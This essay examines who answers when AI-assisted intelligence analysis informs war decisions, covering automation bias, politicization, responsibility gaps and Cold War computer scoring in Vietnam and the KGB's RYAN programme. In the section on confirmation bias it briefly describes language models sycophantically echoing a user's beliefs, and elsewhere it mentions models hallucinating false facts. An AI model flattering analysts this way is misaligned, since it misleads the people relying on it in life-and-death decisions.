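# AI-Generated Intelligence Analysis and Accountability for War Decisions

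## How an intelligence assessment reaches a decision to use force, and who answers for it

An intelligence assessment is a written judgement by analysts about facts or intentions that decision-makers cannot see for themselves, and it states how confident the analysts are. Governments rely on assessments to decide whether a threat is real, whether an enemy is preparing to attack, and which places to strike. For decades, analysts and military staffs prepared them with fairly simple computer tools. Many now also use artificial intelligence (AI) programs that can translate speech, pick out vehicles in satellite images and rank possible targets. Large language models, one type of AI, can summarise documents and draft prose.

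AI-generated analysis reopens the question of who answers when a government uses force based on intelligence that turns out to be wrong. Suppose a president orders an air strike on a warehouse because a report describes it as a weapons store, but the warehouse holds grain and the strike kills the people who work there. One program translated the intercepted phone calls, another picked the building out of satellite images, and a language model drafted the summary that reached the president. An analyst approved the text, and a commander approved the target. The analyst, the commander and the president can each blame one another or the software.

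The example is invented, but the US military has come close to it. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how, during the war with Iran, the military made plans based on a false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship.

### From collection to decision

*AI and expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst writing for the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers delegate the gathering of information, and much of its interpretation, to an intelligence service. A military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles in person, so the service photographs them from space, recruits sources who have access to foreign officials, and intercepts communications. By design, therefore, the person who makes the final decision has not seen most of the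 evidence.

Collection produces raw reports. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026), by a former CIA analyst who also briefed the vice president, explains that a raw report comes with a description of the source and warnings about its reliability, because nobody has yet weighed it against everything else the agencies know. Analysts then combine the new material with the old, judge what is happening and what is likely to happen next, and say how sure they are. Colleagues and other agencies review the draft. The result is a finished report, an assessment in the standard format that readers assume has been reviewed. In the United States, the most consequential judgements go into the President's Daily Brief. Military staffs also use intelligence to propose targets, which a commander approves or rejects.

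The format of an intelligence assessment affects how easily a reader can question it. In July 2026 the White House released a three-page CIA note alleging that the Chinese leadership had resolved in 2018 to defeat President Trump. Curlee points out that the note had no date, serial number, authoring office or description of sources, and none of the usual language of probability. Each of those details gives a reader somebody to ask or something to doubt. Even a properly marked report usually leaves out the alternative hypotheses the analyst considered and how she weighed her sources, according to The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*.

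*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) traces military decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on complex decision trees. Before language models, intelligence agencies used what Brown (2024), in *The Incalculable Element*, calls rudimentary machine learning and computer vision to search large volumes of collected data and spot irregularities in overhead imagery. AI can now be used at almost every stage of the process that leads from an intelligence assessment to a decision to use force.

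| AI task | Where it enters | What a person needs in order to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Processing of intercepted speech and text | The original, and someone who knows the language |
| Image recognition | Processing of satellite and drone pictures | The picture, its date, and other evidence about the site |
| Search | Analysis | Some way of finding what the search did not return |
| Summary | Analysis and briefing | The full documents |
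| Drafting | Writing of the assessment | A source for each factual statement |
| Target nomination | Military planning | The evidence behind the nomination, and time to read it |

AI analysis attracts armed forces mainly because it is fast. The Maven Smart System, a US military platform, combines computer vision with other data to identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that twenty people in an Army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to put information before senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. But with fewer people handling the material, there are fewer who might notice a mistake.

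The use of AI for drafting came later. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told a conference that AI had written an intelligence report, according to Liberty Nation News' *CIA Boasts an Intelligence Report Has Been Written by AI*. CIA Director John Ratcliffe has defended rapid adoption of AI in general terms, saying, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*).

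Drafting deserves more caution than the older uses of AI. An image-recognition program labels an object, and an analyst still has to decide what the label means. A language model produces finished-looking prose, which readers have learned to treat as a sign that somebody competent has thought about the matter. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), a CIA journal article, similarly warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. Models also hallucinate, producing false statements as if they were fact.

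The usual safeguard is human review, a required check by a person before anyone passes on or acts on a machine's output. Its value depends on what is in the right-hand column of the table. A reviewer who has only the summary can correct the wording but little of the substance. Some proposals would also make it harder to find a point at which to review the output, because a reviewer needs a fixed text to approve. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), for example, describes a scheme in which collection, analysis and dissemination run at the same time and adjust to one another, which might well give earlier warning.

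Leaders are free to ignore the intelligence assessments they receive. In 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, delivered an analysis that did not fit President Trump's claim that Iran had decided to build a nuclear weapon. *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* (Betts, 2025) reports that Trump responded, "I don't care what she said." A wrong assessment may therefore explain a leader's decision to use force, or may only serve to justify a decision already made.

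### Politicization, confirmation bias and automation bias

Politicization means shaping intelligence, by pressure, selection or self-censorship, to suit a policy already preferred. Betts describes the opposite norm, under which intelligence officers gather and evaluate evidence but do not use it to promote a policy. Analysts can talk with policymakers without breaching that norm, and they need to hear what a president is worried about if their papers are to be read.

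Curlee, drawing on the political scientist Joshua Rovner, argues that the distortion of intelligence usually starts outside the agencies, when a leader oversells a policy, stakes his credibility on a threat, and then needs the analysis to match. Direct pressure is the easiest form to recognise. In 1967 General William Westmoreland reduced estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam over the objections of a CIA analyst, Samuel Adams, and the scale of the Tet Offensive a few months later exposed the suppressed numbers. In a smaller example from Curlee's own experience, a general in Baghdad in March 2005 sat down at her laptop, deleted a graph that showed attacks rising, and told her to print the result for his call with the president, which she did.

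Pressure can also work without an order. Officials ask the same question repeatedly, or choose who gets access, until analysts know which answer they want. Curlee cites the American estimates of Soviet strategic forces in the 1970s as an example, and thinks this kind of pressure is probably the hardest to prove, because analysts who give in can tell themselves they were persuaded. In selective use, officials bypass analysts instead of pressuring them. They promote the raw reports that fit and leave dissents in the file, as officials did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Self-censorship takes even less effort from officials once analysts have seen colleagues lose their jobs or security clearances, and the evidence of it is the absence of a warning.

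Curlee served in the second Trump administration and is a severe critic of it. The administration says it is removing politics from intelligence. Betts thinks the abuses on the administration's side far outweigh the lapses of intelligence staff, but notes that each party now accuses the other of politicizing intelligence. The accusation is therefore weak evidence on its own.

Politicization can also start lower down, although Warner (2019) observes in *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square* that the literature has concentrated on politicization from the top. The textbook chapter *How Do I Deal With Politicization?* gives a wider definition by Jack Davis, a former senior intelligence officer. It covers an analyst's own motivated distortion of facts, whether to support or oppose a policy, and also a conspicuous disregard for sound method "even if unmotivated". An analyst who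 forwards a machine's draft unread might meet the last part of this definition. That part seems too wide, since it would make every careless analyst a political one, but it does cover a real problem, because an unchecked draft can serve a policy without anyone intending it to.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and trust evidence that fits a belief already held. It can affect analysts who are acting in good faith and under no pressure. An analyst who is sure that a warehouse holds weapons will interpret lorries at the gate as deliveries of weapons, and the absence of lorries as good concealment. Language models may reinforce this bias through sycophancy, their tendency to shift an answer towards what the user appears to believe or want. The analyst may then mistake a restatement of her own suspicion for a second opinion.

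Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it for errors and omissions. Kahn and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when the software labels the warehouse a weapons store and the analyst copies the label. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. For example, the analyst might miss a newer photograph showing sacks of grain because the search did not return it and nobody went looking. Omissions are a particular problem in intelligence work because a document that never appeared on the screen leaves no trace in the analyst's memory or report.

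Better software alone does not cure automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A good record gives people reason to stop checking. The opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion, can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

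In a real failure, these faults are likely to occur together. A leader's known preference shapes the question, the software returns material that supports that preference, and the analyst, who half expected the answer, sees no reason to look further. Separating the faults afterwards is still useful because they need different remedies. A faulty search tool has to be fixed, while analysts who are afraid to report what it finds need protection from dismissal.

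### Who answers, and to whom

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability more narrowly than ordinary speech, where it can mean almost any kind of good government, so that one can check it against the facts. An actor, such as an official or an agency, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a superior, a court or a parliament. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For a decision to use force, accountability is therefore an identifiable person's duty to explain the decision to a body that can judge it and impose consequences.

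The word "may" in Bovens's definition means that a penalty must be possible, though nobody has to suffer one. Without that possibility, the actor is merely supplying information. Consequences can be informal, such as a minister having to resign or publicity ending an official's career. A government that publishes a candid account of a mistaken strike has been transparent, but it has not accounted to anyone unless some forum can question the people involved and act on their answers. The forum also has to find out what happened. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a definition by the political scientist Johan Olsen that starts with "establishing facts and assigning causality". Where software contributed, establishing the facts requires keeping the instructions people gave it, its outputs, and the changes people made.

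The three people in the warehouse case owe different explanations. The analyst must explain to her supervisors how she got from the evidence to the judgement, and her reasoning is held to the standards of the profession. She may have been careful and still wrong. She is also the most exposed of the three, because the superiors who judge her work may want a particular answer. Curlee observes that the American ombudsman for complaints of politicization sits inside the office of the director of national intelligence, which may be the source of the pressure.

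The commander answers to superiors, and potentially to a court, for whether the target he attacked was lawful and whether he took reasonable care to find out. The political leader answers to the legislature and the voters for choosing force at all, and for what he told them about the evidence. Each person must answer for his own part. If an analyst wrote "possibly" and a president said "certainly", an inquiry into the analyst's methods would not address the president's overstatement.

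Accountability may affect how carefully people check automated output before a decision, as well as who answers for the decision afterwards. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put airline pilots through simulated flights with opportunities for automation errors. Telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. This second result came from a post hoc analysis, so it may only show that conscientious pilots tend both to feel accountable and to check more carefully.

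### Many hands, responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

Governments had trouble identifying whom to hold responsible long before language models existed. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, used the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding any of the people who contribute to a decision responsible for it when there are many of them. Thompson (2014) added in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that the gesture often cuts short the search for other responsible people.

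Thompson does not think the search for responsible individuals is hopeless. Whether it succeeds depends largely on how the failure is described. Even if nobody is responsible for "the war", a particular person is responsible for sending on a translation that no linguist had read. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than officials suppose, because some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions, even if he could not have foreseen which subordinate would make the mistake. Hallucination is surely now one of these faults, so an agency head who uses a language model for drafting without requiring source checks cannot claim to be surprised by fabricated content.

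Thompson cites the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately avoided assigning individual blame, as an example of how an inquiry can go wrong. He notes that it used the passive voice in findings such as "information was not shared". A reader cannot tell from this who should have shared the information, or which job to redesign. Thompson thinks investigators should identify individual mistakes as far as possible, separate them from structural defects, and then assign particular people to oversee the structure in future. He concedes that the harm from a large failure can exceed the sum of everyone's individual faults.

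Some philosophers think that learning machines create a harder problem, called a responsibility gap, in which no human can fairly be held responsible for a harm because no one foresaw or controlled the machine's behaviour. The argument comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from the widely accepted condition that a person is responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely how to act. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible while it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it is defective. A machine that keeps learning in use disrupts this arrangement, because its later behaviour depends on experience that neither of them supplied. Society must then either give up such machines, which *The responsibility gap* dismisses as unrealistic, or accept that no one is responsible for some of the harms they cause.

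Matthias also responds to the suggestion that an expert should verify every output. One of his cases is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He says nobody would need the program if a pathologist were available to confirm each diagnosis. Human review of military intelligence has the same problem wherever the software is meant to process more material than people can read.

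Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers could not predict the choice, and may have warned the buyer of the risk. The commanding officer did not control it. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. But Sparrow argues that a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, so armies should not use such weapons. He has a similar worry about cases where a human makes the final decision. For example, a fighter pilot who fires because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile relies on a judgement he did not make. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) raises the same concern about language models in military command, and treats clearer accountability frameworks as a precondition for using them.

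The main objection is that people remain responsible for choosing to rely on the machine. Sparrow raises it himself, with the example of an officer who orders an artillery barrage, accepts that some shells may land in the wrong place, and answers for them. He replies that the comparison fails once a weapon really selects its own targets, because its orders no longer determine what it does. Simpson and Müller (2016) object on different grounds in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, denying that responsibility is the crucial moral question about such weapons.

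The objection looks strong for intelligence assessments, because a person reads the report before force is used and can usually ask for the sources, wait, or decline to act. An official who knows that the software makes mistakes, and has the means to check it, satisfies both of Matthias's conditions. The gap is more plausible for the person at the end of a fast process who sees a target for a few seconds with no access to the evidence. But people designed and approved that process, and Thompson's argument about foreseeable faults applies directly to them.

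Blame may well take a different route. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) borrows her term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. A human operator is in a moral crumple zone when they take the blame for a failure of a largely automated system. Her leading example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, because they had misread what was happening. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level in the steam generator tank, and managers had ignored persistent trouble with clogged filters. The headlines nevertheless blamed human error.

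An analyst who must approve machine drafts faster than she can read their sources would be in a similar position. Her signature would satisfy the rule on human review. If a disaster followed, she would answer for it, but the people who set the pace and bought the software would not.

### Three rival answers

On the pessimistic view, AI makes both distortion and blame-shifting easier. An official who wants a certain conclusion can reword a request until a model produces it, with no analyst there to object or to remember being asked. The resulting text looks as if it has been reviewed. If it proves false, the official can blame the system, and responsibility is spread across many contributors, now including some that no court can punish. Cases in which software replaced a person who would have raised a doubt, or in which officials cited a machine's output to excuse their own choice, would support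 this view.

Others expect AI to expose the same habits. The Cipher Brief proposes that analysts working with well-designed tools deliver a searchable, auditable log of their reasoning instead of the short finished report. If Curlee's slides in Baghdad had been in such a system, it would have kept the graph and a record of the general's deletion. The difficulty Bovens raises about transparency applies here. A log helps only if a forum outside the chain of command can obtain it, understand it and act on it, and the people with the most to fear from it may control who reads it.

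It is also possible that AI changes little, because leaders have always had someone to blame. Westmoreland, for example, lowered his estimates without AI. The political scientist Genevieve Lester, in an essay in Immerman, Betts and colleagues (2023), *The Future of Intelligence*, describes the relation between producers and users of intelligence as historically lopsided, with producers bearing primary responsibility for failures. She thinks newer technology and faster decisions are starting to even it out. If she is wrong, leaders can now blame software as well as analysts, and they will go on escaping consequences as they did before.

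## Computer scoring in the Cold War: Vietnam's hamlet ratings and the Soviet war-warning model

Governments used computers to produce assessments, as well as store the material for them, more than fifty years before language models. In Vietnam, the United States turned monthly questionnaires about rural settlements into a percentage of the population living under government control. In Moscow, the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, used a computer to calculate Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength in order to warn of nuclear attack. Neither program learned from data or wrote prose. People chose the inputs and the weights, so it should be fairly easy to say who was responsible for the results.

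### Grading the hamlets

The American war effort from 1965 to 1967 rested on two policies, according to *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968* (Travis, 1990). Attrition meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, and pacification meant bringing the countryside under the control of the South Vietnamese government. Policymakers and generals built reporting systems to measure progress in both. They used the estimates of enemy strength that Westmoreland reduced in 1967 to track attrition, while the Hamlet Evaluation System, which began that January, tracked pacification.

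A hamlet is a cluster of houses, and several hamlets make up a village. An office in the Pentagon developed the hamlet rating system, and American officers called district senior advisers filled in the questionnaires, according to a *Glossary* (2024) of the system's terms. Each adviser worked alongside the South Vietnamese official who ran the district. The *HES70 technical documentation* describes a monthly record for every hamlet and village, with answers about security, politics, and social and economic conditions. The early form had 18 questions, and IBM machines processed the answers, according to talk notes published by Constant, a Brussels arts organisation.

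Advisers graded each item from A to E, and the computer combined these grades into an overall letter grade for the hamlet. An A meant that the hamlet was secure and faced no threat from the Viet Cong, the Communist insurgents. The veteran Bill Warnock, in *Bill Warnock’s War Story # 6* (2019), remembers the letter grades as a response to the failings of earlier measures of success, such as bodies counted, bombs dropped and rounds fired. The grades were closer to the war's intended aims than those earlier measures were.

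Officials calculated the national figure by dividing the number of people in hamlets graded A, B or C, which they called "relatively secure", by the total population. Whether a hamlet's people counted as secure therefore depended on which side of the line between C and D it fell. In a district with three hamlets, one of 1,000 people graded A, one of 1,500 graded C and one of 2,500 graded D, half the population would count as secure. If the adviser became slightly more hopeful about the largest hamlet and moved it from D to C, the figure would jump from 50 to 100 percent, even if little had changed there. Over the whole country, such jumps would partly cancel out only if advisers were as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful.

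The advisers had reasons to be hopeful. Each was grading the progress of a programme he had come to Vietnam to advance, usually in a posting of a year or less. He could not visit every hamlet each month, and he often depended on an interpreter and on local officials who also wanted good marks. The notes published by Constant describe the result as target-led evaluation with a systematic bias. This politicization was less overt than a general deleting a graph, because nobody had to order an adviser to change a grade.

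By the end of 1967, American officials were telling reporters that about two-thirds of the South Vietnamese lived in relatively secure places. On 17 January 1968, President Lyndon Johnson told Congress that the number living under government protection had grown by more than a million in a year. The Tet Offensive began within two weeks, with attacks on Saigon and most of the provincial capitals.

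The offensive struck mainly at cities and towns, while the questionnaire concerned conditions in hamlets, so the attacks did not prove that the grades were false. An adviser could have graded every hamlet correctly without giving any hint that large enemy forces were preparing to move past them. The figure described where people lived and how safe those places seemed that month. Officials used it in public as evidence that the enemy was losing, but that was a judgement about the enemy's strength and intentions, which advisers were never asked to make on the questionnaire.

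The Army's research unit in Vietnam, the Army Concept Team in Vietnam, examined the system and issued its final *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968) on 1 May, three months after Tet. The study was restricted to official use, so members of the public who had heard the percentage could not read the evaluation.

### The 1970 redesign

The Pentagon then tried to keep the advisers' optimism out of the grades by taking the grading away from them. In the version called HES70, advisers answered factual questions, such as whether armed insurgents had entered the hamlet that month, and a computer weighted the answers and combined them into a grade. The advisers did not see the weights, so they could not work out which answers would produce the grade they wanted.

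Hiding the weights was sensible but solved only part of the problem. It prevented advisers from aiming for a particular grade, but an adviser could still rate a hamlet he had not visited or believe a district chief's false account of a quiet month. A hopeful adviser could also give the better-sounding answer whenever he was unsure, and the computer would treat that answer exactly like one based on a week in the hamlet.

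It is hard to say how much more accurate the new grades were. Researchers doing statistical work with the ratings have mostly relied on the redesigned version, which suggests that they trust it more but does not show that it is more accurate. Testing that would require independent visits to a sample of the same hamlets in the same months. Comparing the grades before and after the change does not help much, because a difference might come from the war or from the new questions. The archived records are in separate files for 1967 to 1969, for HES70 and for a further version in 1971.

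The economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin later found a different problem with the redesigned scores. The computer rounded each hamlet's score before printing it, so two hamlets with almost identical answers could receive different grades. Officers who used the printed grade could not see how close a hamlet had come to a better one. American forces were more likely to bomb a hamlet just below the line than one just above it, so an arbitrary rounding step affected where bombs fell. By comparing such pairs, Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased the insurgents' activity.

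The redesign also made the grade harder to challenge. Under the old system, a superior could ask an adviser why he had given a hamlet a C, and the adviser had to defend his own opinion. Under the new one, the adviser could defend his answers, but he could not defend the grade because he did not know how the computer had reached it. The people who could explain the weights had probably never seen the hamlet. Some of this problem may be unavoidable, because people who can inspect a scoring rule can also learn how to satisfy it.

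The senior officials most closely associated with the optimistic reporting went on to other high posts. Westmoreland became the Army's chief of staff in 1968, and Robert Komer, who had run the American side of pacification, became ambassador to Turkey. Johnson announced in March 1968 that he would not seek another term, so voters could not judge him at a general election on what he had told them about the war's progress.

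### A percentage for the balance of power

RYAN is a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack". Some documents use VRYAN, with an added letter for "surprise". *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, gives the fullest description of the computer model. The board, which advises the president from outside the intelligence agencies, read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The report stayed secret until 2015, and the names of many sources are still redacted in the released version.

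According to the Advisory Board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s to track what Soviet officials called the correlation of forces, the overall balance of military, economic and political power. The KGB told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess this balance without a computer. The program was running before the end of the decade.

Military and economic specialists built the Soviet model around factors they considered decisive in the Second World War. It held more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo reportedly received monthly results.

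The model fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it. In other words, the score was 100 times Soviet power divided by American power. The Advisory Board gives these values:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 100 | The United States, by definition |
| 70 | A desirable margin for the Soviet Union |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The Soviet Union's calculated score in 1984 |
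| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

The board reports a score only for 1984. It describes the model's earlier output as increasingly unwelcome but gives no number for 1981, 1982 or 1983, so its account cannot show what the model's scores were at the time of the supposed crisis. The board did estimate what a similar calculation would have found, but it used American simulations, so the result is not a score from the Soviet model. Its figures suggested that after a surprise American attack, Soviet strategic forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed.

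A ratio of this kind can fall while the Soviet Union is growing stronger. If Soviet power grew by 5 percent and American power by 15 percent, a score of 50 would drop to below 46. The score would fall the same way whether the American growth came from new missiles or a healthy civilian economy, and it would not show what an American president intended to do.

KGB analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, and they built a program to measure how close it was to doing so. The program could not test that assumption, because every result depended on it. A Politburo reader alarmed by a score of 45 was therefore reacting partly to an opinion about American motives that the KGB had held before it built the program.

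One source told the Advisory Board that the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. But the board found no evidence that the model was connected to war plans or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on its results, and it said the model's influence on the leadership was unclear. It still suspected that the numbers influenced the top leaders, nearly all of whom had trained as engineers and might have respected a method presented as scientific.

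### How orders for warning signs produced warning signs

RYAN also involved collecting reports from abroad. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. A special institute had until November to draw up instructions for KGB stations. Some officers in the field thought the rush had led to badly conceived requirements.

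The instructions told officers to look for indicators, meaning events that might precede an attack. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer report in *Forecasting Nuclear War* that a February 1983 telegram to the London station listed seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers were to find out how much blood British blood banks held, watch the places where leaders made nuclear decisions, and keep track of the heads of churches and banks. The full catalogue eventually reached 292 indicators. Miles reports in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that these included unusually full car parks at the White House, the mass slaughter of livestock and the closing of museums to move their contents.

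An indicator is useful only if it is much more likely to appear before an attack than at other times. Blood drives, full car parks and military exercises are common in peacetime. If each of 292 indicators had a one-in-twenty chance of appearing in an ordinary month, watchers would find about fifteen a month on average, even with no attack being prepared. One in twenty is an invented figure, and it is probably too low for many items on the list.

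Headquarters made matters worse by requiring reports every two weeks, even when there was nothing new. According to the Advisory Board, none of the London officers doing this work believed an attack was imminent, and two of them told the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken. They still sent what they could find. In March 1984 the station sent Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. The station also reported a local appeal for blood donors because it met a requirement on the list, and headquarters praised the report as especially interesting.

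The cables often left out the source of the information and what might explain it, so an official in Moscow could not easily tell a newspaper story from a report by an agent inside a ministry. Reports from several stations would seem to confirm one another, although each station was answering the same request. The Advisory Board called this a self-reinforcing cycle, in which the leaders' anxiety produced more reports, which made them more anxious. This was confirmation bias across an organisation, and it occurred even though many of the people collecting the evidence did not believe what the leaders feared. The KGB also encouraged competition among allied services. One official called Czechoslovak reporting on American civil defence "priceless" and ranked the Czechoslovak service second only to the KGB, with the East Germans third.

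Much of this account comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British. Schaefer and colleagues report that he described a "vicious circle" in which officers had to send alarming information even when they doubted it. He is a strong witness on how his own station behaved, and the East German files confirm that the KGB wanted reports on such indicators. But he knew only second-hand what leaders in Moscow made of those reports.

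The KGB noticed some of these problems. In August 1984 one of its generals, Lev Shapkin, visited East Berlin, and the East German intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, recorded their talks in his *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984). Shapkin warned about being misled by the many Western activities that resembled preparations for war. He wanted to keep only indicators of preparations that an attacker could not do without. The KGB had also decided not to show the list of indicators to the units collecting the information, and gave them general assignments based on it instead, partly for secrecy and partly to avoid "boilerplate language". Like the Americans who hid the weights from advisers in Vietnam, the KGB had realised that people tend to give the answers they know will score.

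### What the computer contributed

Miles, a historian who used archives from across the former Soviet bloc, doubts that RYAN was a working warning system in 1983. He describes it as a research and development project run from a KGB research institute. That October, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that the central decisions about it were still to come. Officials kept arguing about which indicators to include and did not settle the list until 1986. Many distrusted using computers for this. Wolf later called the whole effort a "burdensome waste of time".

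Wolf's note supports this account. The KGB had set up a division to run RYAN only in July 1984, with 50 of the 300 posts set aside for the project. The division's internal structure was still tentative. Drawing on Soviet experience, Shapkin warned his hosts that ambitious computer projects might never come into operation.

This is hard to reconcile with the Advisory Board's model, whose results had gone to the Politburo every month for years. The two accounts may use one name for two different systems. The board's model compared the overall power of two countries, while most of the documents Miles cites concern a system for weighing the signs of an imminent attack. The KGB could have had the first running while the second remained unfinished. This is only a guess, but if it is right, telegrams, deadlines and ambitious officials were enough to produce the cycle of alarming reports, and the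 computer had little to do with it.

### Did Soviet leaders fear war in 1983?

The dispute centres on Able Archer 83, an exercise from 7 to 11 November 1983 in which NATO practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some historians believe Soviet leaders thought it might be cover for a real attack and came close to striking first. Others think neither happened.

The Advisory Board concluded that the fear was genuine, based on both the exercise and broader changes in Soviet readiness. Before 1980, Soviet missile submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours; by the middle of the decade they could launch within 20 minutes. In January 1983 Moscow added a new alert condition for a surprise attack already in progress. During Able Archer, Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in earlier years. Air units suspended ordinary flights,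 probably to keep aircraft available for combat, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. However, American intelligence detected no large-scale preparations for war, and the board admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge.

Fischer (1997), in a study for the CIA, also judged that genuine Soviet fear was closer to the truth than the theory that Moscow had invented the scare. American analysts had mostly taken the opposite view at the time. A CIA paper from December 1983, later published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, said that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war and did not expect a military confrontation soon.

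Miles gives several reasons for doubting that the exercise caused a crisis. East German military intelligence knew the script in advance and told its readers that the nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's view of the world situation. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo's first meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic business, although it had held an emergency session in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. Several senior Soviet officials later said the exercise had never come to their attention. Gordievsky himself said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously.

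He also points to the night of 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided at once that the alarm was false, and the General Staff accepted his judgement. Miles argues that commanders who really expected an attack would have been much slower to dismiss the warning. The argument has some force, but one officer's judgement on one night is weak evidence of what a government believed. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, finds Miles persuasive but notes that the details of the Petrov incident remain disputed.

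Sources also disagree about the timing. Miles says the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons, which would be surprising if Soviet commanders were frightened. The Advisory Board thought the alert ended by 11 November. A letter reprinted as Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017) corrected a third writer, Gordon Barrass, for saying the exercise started on 2 November.

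Neither side has the evidence to settle the matter. The board worked from Western intelligence and defectors, and Torigian uses its report as a warning against trying to understand a foreign government through American archives alone. Miles had documents from the Soviet side, but the KGB's archives have never been generally open, and many of his witnesses spoke years later, when they had reason to belittle a defector. Schaefer and colleagues had no access to any RYAN report from November 1983. Soviet leaders seem to have worried seriously in the early 1980s that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first. The evidence that they nearly went to war over Able Archer is much weaker, and the evidence that a computer brought them to that point is even weaker.

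### Who could question the assessment

American intelligence agencies also failed, though their failure involved no computer score. In May and August 1984 they told the president that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Advisory Board objected less to the conclusion than to its certainty. Analysts had explained away facts that did not fit and had not considered the consequences of being wrong.

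It proposed that on questions this serious, an assessment should judge separately how likely each main explanation is to be true and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. If analysts thought there was a one-in-five chance that the fear was real, their single best answer would be that it was propaganda. In a fuller assessment, they would tell the president that it was probably propaganda, but that he might still want to postpone a provocative exercise. A score such as 45, or a statement that two-thirds of a population is secure, leaves out the same information as the single best answer.

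In November 1983 the American officers in charge had no such guidance. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and recommended that American forces not raise their own in response. The board thought this was the right decision but that the officers had made it by instinct. Perroots raised the matter again as he retired in 1989, and his complaint led to the board's inquiry. The board, which was outside the agencies, examined and criticised the assessments, but the public could not read its findings for another quarter of a century.

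The Soviet system had no comparable forum. KGB specialists chose the model's inputs and thresholds, and KGB leaders chose what stations abroad should look for. The sceptical officers in London could complain to the head of their station, but he answered to the headquarters demanding the reports. Only a few Politburo members reportedly discussed the results. Kryuchkov, one of RYAN's strongest supporters, became head of the KGB in 1988. In April 1989 his officers were still compiling monthly reports on signs of a Western surprise attack, and the KGB did not close the project until late 1991, weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

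## The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

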